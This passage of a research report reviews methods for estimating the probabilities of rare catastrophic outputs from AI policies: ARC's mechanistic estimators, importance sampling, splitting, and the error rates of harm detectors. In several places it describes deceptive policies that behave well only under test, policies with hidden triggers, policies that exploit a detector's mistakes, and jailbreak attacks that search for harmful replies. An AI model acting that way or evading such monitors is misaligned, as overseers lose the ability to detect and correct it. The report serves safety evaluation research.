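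ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that the two layers do similar work and treat h(x) as one coin flip that the network uses twice. That would give the right answer of 1, but it requires modeling all the layers at once, and ARC found a second problem with doing so. The activations in a real run are always consistent with one another because they all come from the same input. If a model of the activations allows impossible combinations, it will predict that a network that checks its own activations for consistency sometimes fails the check, even though it never does.

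Allowing only possible combinations of activations doesn't work either. Suppose a function has N possible inputs and is equally likely to return 1 on exactly one of them or on none, but telling which is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of its flag probability is 1/(2N). However, a distribution over only possible activations corresponds to some distribution over real inputs, so it can give a positive estimate only if it includes an input that the detector would flag. The analyst therefore still needs a catastrophic input, which the method was supposed to avoid.

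ARC's tentative solution is to stop modelling a full distribution and carry forward only summary statistics, such as means and covariances, even if no actual distribution could have all of them at once. Its later work on estimation also relies on summary statistics.

### A detector that reasons at length

These examples have only a few layers, while the slow, careful detectors ARC has in mind would have far more. *Competing with sampling* suggests building a detector from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate whether the policy is doing anything suspicious.

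Readers of ARC's original proposal objected that this multiplies the number of layers. If a 100-layer network writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it reaches a verdict, the calculation runs through a million layers, and the method makes a new approximation at each one. An ARC researcher replied that the estimates only have to avoid getting much worse as the calculation gets longer. He argued that a model's own reasoning does not degrade as it gets longer, so something must keep it stable, and a good estimator would have to capture whatever that is. His argument is a reason to think a good estimator could exist, but it does not provide a way to build one.

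Another objection concerns the choice of tokens. Within a single pass through a network, a small change in the activations usually makes a small change in the result, but when the model chooses a token, a tiny change in two logits can turn a "yes" into a "no", and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. After ten such choices there could be 1,024 different lines of reasoning. A single Gaussian would have to describe all of them, and its mean might lie halfway between "yes" and "no", a value that no real run has. The objector doubted that any of ARC's methods could show that a detector's reasoning always ends in the verdict "safe" after it has raised and dismissed several warning signs.

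ARC's researcher agreed there was a gap but thought it was probably not that bad. He said that estimating through even one pass is likely to be very hard and to require working with the concepts the network uses, not just its raw activations. Following a written chain of reasoning would need roughly the same ability. If he is right, the Gaussian method is more a demonstration of what the eventual solution has to do than a first version of it.

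Real detectors will also call tools, and the researcher agreed that they would probably combine networks with things like Python and the scientific literature. He suggested that the estimator could replace the tool with the network's predictions of what the tool will return, or learn some general regularities in how the tool behaves. Either might work for routine calls. But a detector is most likely to run a simulation when it can't predict the result, which is when its predictions are the worst substitute for the tool.

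A detector that classified each output in a single pass would avoid all three objections. It would also need little enough compute to run on every output in deployment. One reader argued that developers could then monitor the policy and get most of the benefit without estimating anything. ARC's researcher replied that monitoring catches catastrophic outputs when they occur but does not produce a model that is unlikely to generate them. He also conceded that the plan was not that likely to work exactly as hoped.

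### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. ARC conjectures that for every kind of network and any number of sample runs, there is an estimator that deduces an estimate of the average output from the network's structure, takes about as long as the sampling, and has an expected squared error no larger than sampling's. The estimator may use a short *explanation* of that structure, a string not much longer than the network's list of weights. In this principle, the network can be the whole composed function, C∘M.

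ARC calls such an estimator *mechanistic*, though it says it has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it has not. Suppose a network reads 30 bits, a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸, because without a reason to expect the same output elsewhere, it keeps the estimate of 0 for the remaining billion inputs. This is the right approach for a policy that might behave well only during tests, although it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

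As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the *context*, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts that the explanation cannot depend on. In another version, ARC also requires that the explanation can be found by a second process that runs alongside training and uses about as much compute.

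Even if the principle is true, matching sampling is not enough for rare events. With a flag probability of 10⁻⁹ and a million runs, sampling has a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the probability. An estimator could match that by always returning 0. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Its hopes for estimating catastrophe probabilities depend on this improvement over sampling.

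### What the 2026 estimator guarantees

ARC has since proved a result of this kind for one family of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks had random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method extends the Gaussian one by also carrying forward higher *cumulants*, the statistics that come after the mean and covariance and measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

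For a network with n units in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to get a typical error of ε. The new method needs time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the number of layers is fixed. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. In theory, widening the network would restore the advantage, but its decline with depth is a bad sign for detectors whose reasoning runs through a million layers.

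The team also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than one in 5,695. It beat every alternative they tried down to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695, and it used no observed examples of the event. This is the best evidence so far that following distributions through a network can measure the probabilities of events that sampling misses, but it comes from small, untrained networks.

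The theorem guarantees less than the experiment found. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the result as an estimate to within an additive error ε, averaged over settings of the weights. The allowed error stays the same however small the true value is. If ε is one in a million, an answer of 0 is acceptable whether the flag probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens on only one combination. Someone who knows nothing about the lock can guess that it never opens and be almost exactly right in absolute terms.

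Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% requires a much smaller ε, 10⁻¹⁰. At 256 units per layer, this means tracking cumulants up to about the ninth order, whereas the experiments stopped at the fourth. Ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed running time is about four million times that of naive sampling, which needs around 100 billion runs. In practice the method may do much better than its guarantee, as it did in the rare-event test.

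Averaging over weights is a separate limitation. Suppose the typical error over random networks is one in a million. One network in a million could still have a flag probability of one in 1,000 and an estimate of 0, because its squared error of 10⁻⁶ would add only 10⁻¹² to the average squared error. Such an exception hardly matters for networks with random weights, but training searches through an immense number of possible networks for one with particular behaviour. A deceptive policy would be the kind of network that almost never arises by chance.

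Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. *Competing with sampling* explains why the method might fail later in training, even in a network with one hidden layer where only the final weights change. The method saves time by ignoring high-order cumulants, which are small in a random network, but training can make them the largest. ARC's summary of the 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, calls the ability to handle trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use. ARC's public contest to improve the estimators, which has at least $100,000 in prizes according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is also about random MLPs.

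For trained networks, ARC is relying on its plan to record structure during training. Cryptographers widely believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide their workings that well, studying them after training would be hopeless. For a composed function, the plan probably requires recording structure during the detector's training as well as the policy's, since the detector's weights are part of the same network. A developer who built a detector from another company's finished model might have no record of its original training.

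An ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He would consider good examples on simple models of computation a major success, and continued failure to find them a major warning sign.

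## What has been estimated so far, from single tokens to harm classifiers

Researchers have studied trained language models without waiting for ARC's theory. They can choose an event much simpler than a catastrophe, measure its true probability by brute force, and see which methods get close to that probability with far fewer runs.

Wu and Hilton defined the event as the model outputting a target token, t. Their policies were three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They wrote eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words, and fragments of Python that start with "if". Prompts in another distribution look like "A for American R for Return C for crack" and end with a random letter and the word "for", so the model can predict the next word by looking back for the one that went with that letter.

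To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range if there were fewer. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Even a token at the top of the range would appear less than once, on average, in that many random inputs. Naive sampling therefore can't distinguish these tokens, so they represented it by the best single guess for all of them.

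### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the event common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. In the earlier adding machine example, the detector flags a sum of 3 once in a million draws. If the tester makes each bit 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01, the detector flags one draw in eight. The real distribution produces 111 only (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶, times as often, so each flag gets a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability, and a hundred draws give a rough estimate of it.

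With a language model, the tester doesn't know in advance which inputs to favour. The event itself gives no clue, since it is 0 on nearly every input. The logit of the target token is more helpful, because it can be higher on one input than on another even when the model outputs t on neither. Wu and Hilton's better method on the largest model samples inputs with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

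where p(x) is the input's original probability, Mₜ(x) is the logit of t, and T controls how strongly the sampler prefers high logits.

Nobody can sample from q directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks one position in the input and uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise the target logit. It proposes a replacement with a high estimate, then accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under q. After discarding the early steps, the method counts only the inputs on which the model outputs t, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).

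The simpler method samples each position independently, without a walk. It scores each token in each position by its average effect on the target logit, and samples high-scoring tokens more often. This works well if the tokens' effects are roughly additive, but it can't represent a model that outputs t only when, say, the last two tokens match.

### Recombining activations

Unlike those two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find inputs that produce t. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the logits, a list of 512 numbers for each input. It then rescales these lists so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally across inputs. In the rescaled space, it looks for the point closest to the average at which the model would output t, and draws a line from the average towards that point.

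QLD next splits each recorded activation into a part along the line, a, and the remainder, b. If the two parts are independent, the a from one input could have occurred with the b from another. Pairing every a with every b turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce t. Sorting the a values allows QLD to count the pairs that would produce t without checking every pair.

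The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. If a alone determines whether the model outputs t, the pairing adds nothing, because it only reuses the same values of a. In Wu and Hilton's idealised example with an even split, the number of samples needed falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

As a baseline, they also fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit, and used it to estimate the probability that the target logit is the highest.

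### Which methods did best

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
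| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method at every model size, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than predicting a constant. But even the best method was not very accurate on the four-layer model. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if its estimates were always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high.

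The random walk overtook the simpler method as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models relying more on interactions between tokens. The difference is largest on the prompts that pair letters with words, where the simpler method scored 0.80 against the random walk's 1.23 with one layer, but 2.30 against 0.55 with four (lower is better).

QLD's one practical advantage is that it can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, while importance sampling needs new runs for each. This would matter less for a catastrophe detector, which defines a single event. QLD's weakness is that it assumes a and b are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its estimates improved for a while and then levelled off, still worse than those from importance sampling.

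They are still more interested in methods like QLD, because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, since one can treat the output as random. Importance sampling would fail for the same reason on a policy that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. QLD might not help with such a policy either, but it doesn't depend on finding the input that triggers the failure.

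### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, uses the same models and distributions to test another approach. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose each sample has a score s, and the event occurs when s reaches a threshold τ. With increasing levels L₁, L₂, and so on up to τ,

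Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

If there are six levels and one sample in ten gets from each level to the next, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but the tester only has to measure probabilities of one in ten.

The algorithm starts with a population of ordinary samples and sets the first level so that a chosen share of them are above it. It replaces the rest with copies of those above the level. It moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a copy below the level, so that they spread out over the region above it. It repeats these steps, raising the level each time until it reaches τ, and multiplies the shares together to get the estimate.

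Small random moves are hard to make in text, because changing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu therefore make them in the model's final activations, which are continuous. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when this margin reaches 0. They fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, to real activations and draw the starting population from it. In tuning, the Gaussian versions had a median loss about five times higher.

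Splitting needs a graded score. If the tester knew only whether the model had output t, every sample in the starting population would almost certainly score 0, and the tester could not rank the samples to set a first level. A neural detector provides a graded score. For example, a harm detector might give 0.01 to a plan for a bakery, 0.2 to a plan that orders unusual chemicals and 0.6 to one that also hides the order, and the tester could use these numbers as levels.

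The detector's score has to vary enough to be useful, though. Eshra and colleagues, who apply splitting to whole prompts and use reply length as the score, warn that ties between scores can bias the estimate. A detector trained to give confident verdicts might score almost every ordinary output at 0.000, which is nearly as uninformative as a plain "no". Outputs with middling scores also may not lie on the way to the worst ones. If a policy misbehaves only when the input contains a secret phrase, its outputs might be entirely harmless on every other input, including inputs that miss the phrase by one letter.

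### Why the ranking depends on the penalty

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is 0, and their methods often returned 0. They therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, and checked the fit on tokens they had not used for fitting. But a tester who needs an estimate because the true probabilities are unknown could not make this adjustment.

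Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e.

The integral adds up the penalty between the true value and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) makes errors near zero count more, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. The result is also weighted so that a given relative error receives about the same penalty at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, with ε set to 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes the low estimate nearly five times as much as the high one.

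With α at 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. With α at 2, QLD beat splitting, although the estimates were the same in both comparisons. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while the splitting estimates are centred closer to the truth but more scattered, so some are far too low. A heavy penalty on low estimates therefore favours QLD. The importance sampling methods often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, and these zeros are visible without the fitted curve.

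The larger penalty suits ARC's search for deliberate catastrophes. But a method can also do well under that penalty by overestimating every probability, and such a method is less useful for telling a dangerous policy from a safe one.

The sampled estimates used as true probabilities are also uncertain for tokens this rare. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Splitting's advantage is mostly among the rarest tokens, where this noise is worst, although the paper reports that the methods' own errors are much larger. More fundamentally, some of the activations the algorithm reaches may not correspond to any possible text, in which case the estimate would include failures that no input could cause.

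### A harm classifier in the detector's place

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a real harm classifier in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT and added no jailbreaks. The benchmark's neural judge scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted replies scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. In this report's notation, M is the chatbot and C is the judge with its threshold. C receives both the request and the reply.

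Their probability is over the model's possible replies to one fixed request, called q(x) earlier, and not over random inputs. It can be small but positive even for a model that seems to refuse reliably. They first generated one reply per request by always choosing the most likely token, then 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one reply the judge classified as harmful, so any mistakes by the judge affect these figures.

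| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample replies from a steered proxy, a copy of the model with a vector added to its activations to make refusals less likely, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proxy.

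This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas naive sampling would have only about a 5% chance of producing any harmful replies in that many. They also tested two less dramatic failures, flattery and made-up facts, using another language model as the judge. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

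The brute-force estimates limit how far anyone can check these results. If the probability of a harmful reply is 10⁻³, 10,000 samples should contain ten on average, but a count of ten is compatible with probabilities from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁴, the expected count is only one. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies. The method gives some estimates that are far too small for 10,000 samples to confirm or refute, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

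Unchecked estimates from importance sampling can be wrong when the proxy rarely produces some of the failures that matter under the original model, a problem Yang and colleagues call *under-coverage*. Suppose the adding machine's detector flags a sum of 2 or more, which has a true probability of 2.98 × 10⁻⁴. A tester makes each of the first two bits 1 half the time, but makes the third bit 1 only once in 10,000 draws. The input 110 then comes up often, while 101, 011 and 111 hardly ever do. About 93% of the time, a thousand draws will include none of those three, and the estimate will be around 10⁻⁴, a third of the correct value. If 101 does turn up once, its large weight pushes the estimate to about 14 times the correct value. Most testers would get the low estimate and see no sign of a problem, because their samples would still contain many failures.

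A steered chatbot used as a proxy could have the same fault. Steering might make it comply cheerfully with harmful requests, while the original model's rare failures mostly begin with a refusal and then drift into compliance. The proxy may then produce many harmful replies that don't resemble the original model's failures.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a proxy. They pause periodically and shift more of the sampling to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this kind, if the algorithm splits a reply into four copies, each copy gets a quarter of the original's weight, so the total probability stays correct. Because a harm judge normally scores only finished replies, they use the model's internal activations to assess unfinished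 ones. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than naive sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and modern large models.

### From one request to many

An estimate for one request may be far off for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the paraphrase "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. This was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, so it isn't typical, but the worst requests can dominate an average. If one user in 25 used that paraphrase and the rest used the original, the overall probability would be about 0.008, practically all of it from the paraphrase.

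The tester therefore needs to know how high q(x) gets on requests outside the test set. Jones and colleagues, who call q(x) the *elicitation probability*, forecast this by extrapolation. They mostly use the sentence and keyword stand-ins described earlier, because a model can compute the probabilities of those stand-ins without generating thousands of replies.

Their forecast extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for extremes such as record floods and heatwaves, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

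For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 3/4. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5, then about 3.4 and 2.5. A tester with 1,000 queries would therefore forecast that the worst query in a million has an elicitation probability of around 0.003, although none of the tested queries had a probability close to that.

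To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

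They also ran a smaller test closer to a real detector, sampling at least 100 whole replies to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for the keyword. The highest probabilities often followed the expected line here too, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

These forecasts cover deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, with queries from the same distribution. Extending the line further assumes that the riskiest queries are more extreme versions of the risky ones in the test. This is plausible for chemistry questions, where some wordings are more persuasive than others, but much less plausible for a policy with a hidden trigger. If one query in a billion contains the trigger and the policy behaves perfectly on the rest, the ten highest scores in any feasible test come from queries unrelated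 to the trigger.

### The distance to a catastrophe detector

In a September 2026 review of this literature, Eshra and colleagues observe that existing methods typically restrict the event to specific features of the output, hold the prompt fixed, or rely on the model's internals. Wu and Hilton estimate probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ over random inputs, but only for a single token of output. Angell and colleagues apply a neural judge to full replies, but they fix the request and can check probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴.

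A study can more easily combine random inputs with full answers from modern models when a program can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a million evaluations to estimate how often models get templated maths problems wrong. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark score would hide. But wrong maths answers are easy to recognise, and these failure rates are hundreds of thousands of times higher than one in a billion.

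David Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, gives a small example that combines the missing pieces. A model receives ten random words and writes a 100-word reply, and the event is a reply with a threatening ending. The inputs are as simple as Wu and Hilton's, and the detector could be a small neural classifier. The task is much easier than judging an engineering plan, but none of the methods above would transfer to it unchanged.

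The random walk through inputs uses the gradient of a single logit. The natural replacement for that logit here is the detector's score, but the score depends on at least 100 tokens that the model chooses after reading the ten words, and an ordinary gradient doesn't pass through a choice between tokens. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method and QLD both work on the policy's last activations before it chooses one token, but no single choice determines whether a story ends with a threat. They could work on the detector's last activations instead, since those depend on the whole reply, but they would then have to extrapolate from the activations that harmless replies produce to those that threats would produce. Angell and colleagues' method could handle the replies, but it would need to be combined with a way of finding the rare sets of ten words that make a threat likely.

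Checking the answer would also take far more work. To measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ as roughly as Wu and Hilton did, a tester would need 4.3 billion replies, or more than 430 billion passes through the model, and the detector would have to run on every reply. A person could then check whether the few flagged replies really had threatening endings, but if the replies were plans for a chemical plant, an expert might need several days to check each one.

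## When a flagged output is not a catastrophe

Every detector makes mistakes, and if real catastrophes are rare enough, nearly all the outputs it flags will be harmless. An expert who spent several days checking each flagged plan might find that almost none were dangerous.

Two numbers describe how often a detector is wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of real catastrophes that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The *true catastrophe rate*, or true rate for short, is the probability that an output really is catastrophic, whatever the detector's verdict. Every output is either catastrophic or harmless, so there are only two ways to get a flag. Either the policy causes a catastrophe and the detector catches it, or the policy does something harmless and the detector flags it anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives

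flag probability = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the true rate of catastrophic outputs is 10⁻⁷, and the detector flags 80% of catastrophic outputs and 0.01% of harmless ones. The probability that it flags a given output is then about 1.0008 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times the true rate. In 10 billion outputs there would be about 1,000 catastrophes. The detector would flag about 800 of them, along with about a million harmless outputs, so only about 0.08% of the flagged outputs would be catastrophes.

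A perfect estimator of the flag probability doesn't help, because it would return 1.0008 × 10⁻⁴. That is almost the same as the flag probability of a policy that never caused a catastrophe, which would be 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴ with the same detector.

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is itself the probability of a rare event. By the 3/n formula, showing this would take about 37 million harmless outputs with no false alarms. ARC's methods can't replace this test because they analyse functions that a computer can evaluate. No program can decide whether a flagged output is really harmless, and if one could, it would be a better detector than C.

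### How often current detectors are wrong

The false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ in this example is lower than any reported for a current harm detector on a realistic mix of inputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely used safety judges on 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% |
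| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

The test included only 50 harmless replies, so a judge that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The error rates also changed with writing style. When another model rewrote the replies as stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%, even though a person who relabelled the stories agreed with all the original labels. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each reply, WildGuard missed every harmful one.

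More recent models still flag harmless items and miss harmful ones. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini flagged about 10% and missed 19%. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harms they were not designed to cover.

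Some of these benchmarks deliberately include harmless items that look dangerous, so ordinary use should produce fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate is an average over the harmless outputs that D leads to, so it can change a great deal with D. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters built to block help with weapons, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but on 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average false-alarm rate of under 1.5% for a detector that uses a model's activations. That detector raised no false alarms on code or school mathematics, but flagged 3% to 6% of a set of general instructions. An engineering assistant's harmless plans would probably resemble the hard chemistry questions more than the school mathematics, so they may cause more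 false alarms.

Anthropic has reported much lower figures for real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of these filters on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. It flagged 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Two versions that needed more computing power flagged slightly less, 0.036% and 0.038%. Some of the flags may have been correct, so these figures are upper limits on the false-alarm rates. If most of the flags were false, even the lowest rate is thousands of times too high for half the flags in the example above to be real.

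*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced by attacks on four language models. Human raters judged 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which agrees with the counts.) The raters applied a loose standard, counting a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

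One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. That reply can as easily be a false alarm as a harmful reply. In the audit's example, the attack that the judge rated most successful was the least successful once the auditors corrected for false alarms. Angell and colleagues used a judge from the same benchmark when they generated 10,000 replies to each request and counted the requests with at least one harmful reply. They used no attacks and a higher threshold, so the 22% doesn't apply to their results. But if their judge had a false-alarm rate of only 10⁻⁴ per reply, a model that never wrote a harmful reply would still get at least one flag on 63% of requests.

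Rarity makes these problems worse, but detectors can fail even when the event is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, and assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. It counts a monitor as useful only if it misses no more than 25% of those cases and at least 70% of its warnings are correct. None of the models tested met both conditions. A monitor that only just met them could have a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8% when 8% of cases are unethical, but only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if the true rate were 10⁻⁷.

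### Subtracting the false alarms

If a tester knows both error rates, the obvious solution is to correct for them. Rearranging the equation gives

true rate = (flag probability − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which two statisticians published in 1978, for language models that grade other models' answers. The tester estimates the judge's two error rates on a set of answers that people have also graded. The correction works well when the event is common. In simulations with a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, the corrected scores were close to the true ones, whether few or most of the answers were good.

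For a rare catastrophe, however, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, the flag probability is 1.0008 × 10⁻⁴ and the false-alarm rate is 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester's estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1% too low, the corrected rate is more than 13 times the true rate. If it is 1% too high, the corrected rate is negative.

To get the true rate to within about 10% this way, the tester would need to measure the false-alarm rate on about 1.6 trillion outputs that people had labelled harmless. People could get the same precision without the detector by labelling only a billion outputs, which would include about a hundred catastrophes.

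Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using, assuming that it can mark unlimited answers and only human labels are scarce. By their formula, if a judge is right 99% of the time on both good and bad answers, correcting its scores works better than using the human labels directly only when the true rate of bad answers is between about 1% and 99%. For rarer events, the human labels are better used to look for the event itself.

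Labeling only the outputs that the detector flags would take much less work. In the example, experts who checked 125,000 flags would find about a hundred real catastrophes. They could then work out how often the policy causes catastrophes that the detector catches, but they would still need the detection rate to work out how many it misses. Importance sampling makes these checks possible because it produces flagged outputs, whereas a method that follows distributions through the layers produces only a probability.

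### What ARC asks of a detector

ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching anything the policy does that people would consider a catastrophe, and that it is possible to find a useful policy that almost never triggers C.

The second property is weaker than requiring a low false-alarm rate on every policy. Suppose a detector flags every plan that stores hydrogen at high pressure, even the safe ones. It would raise many false alarms on one engineering assistant but almost none on another that had learned to avoid such plans. A policy trained with C can learn to avoid false alarms as well as catastrophes, though it may also learn to exploit C's mistakes.

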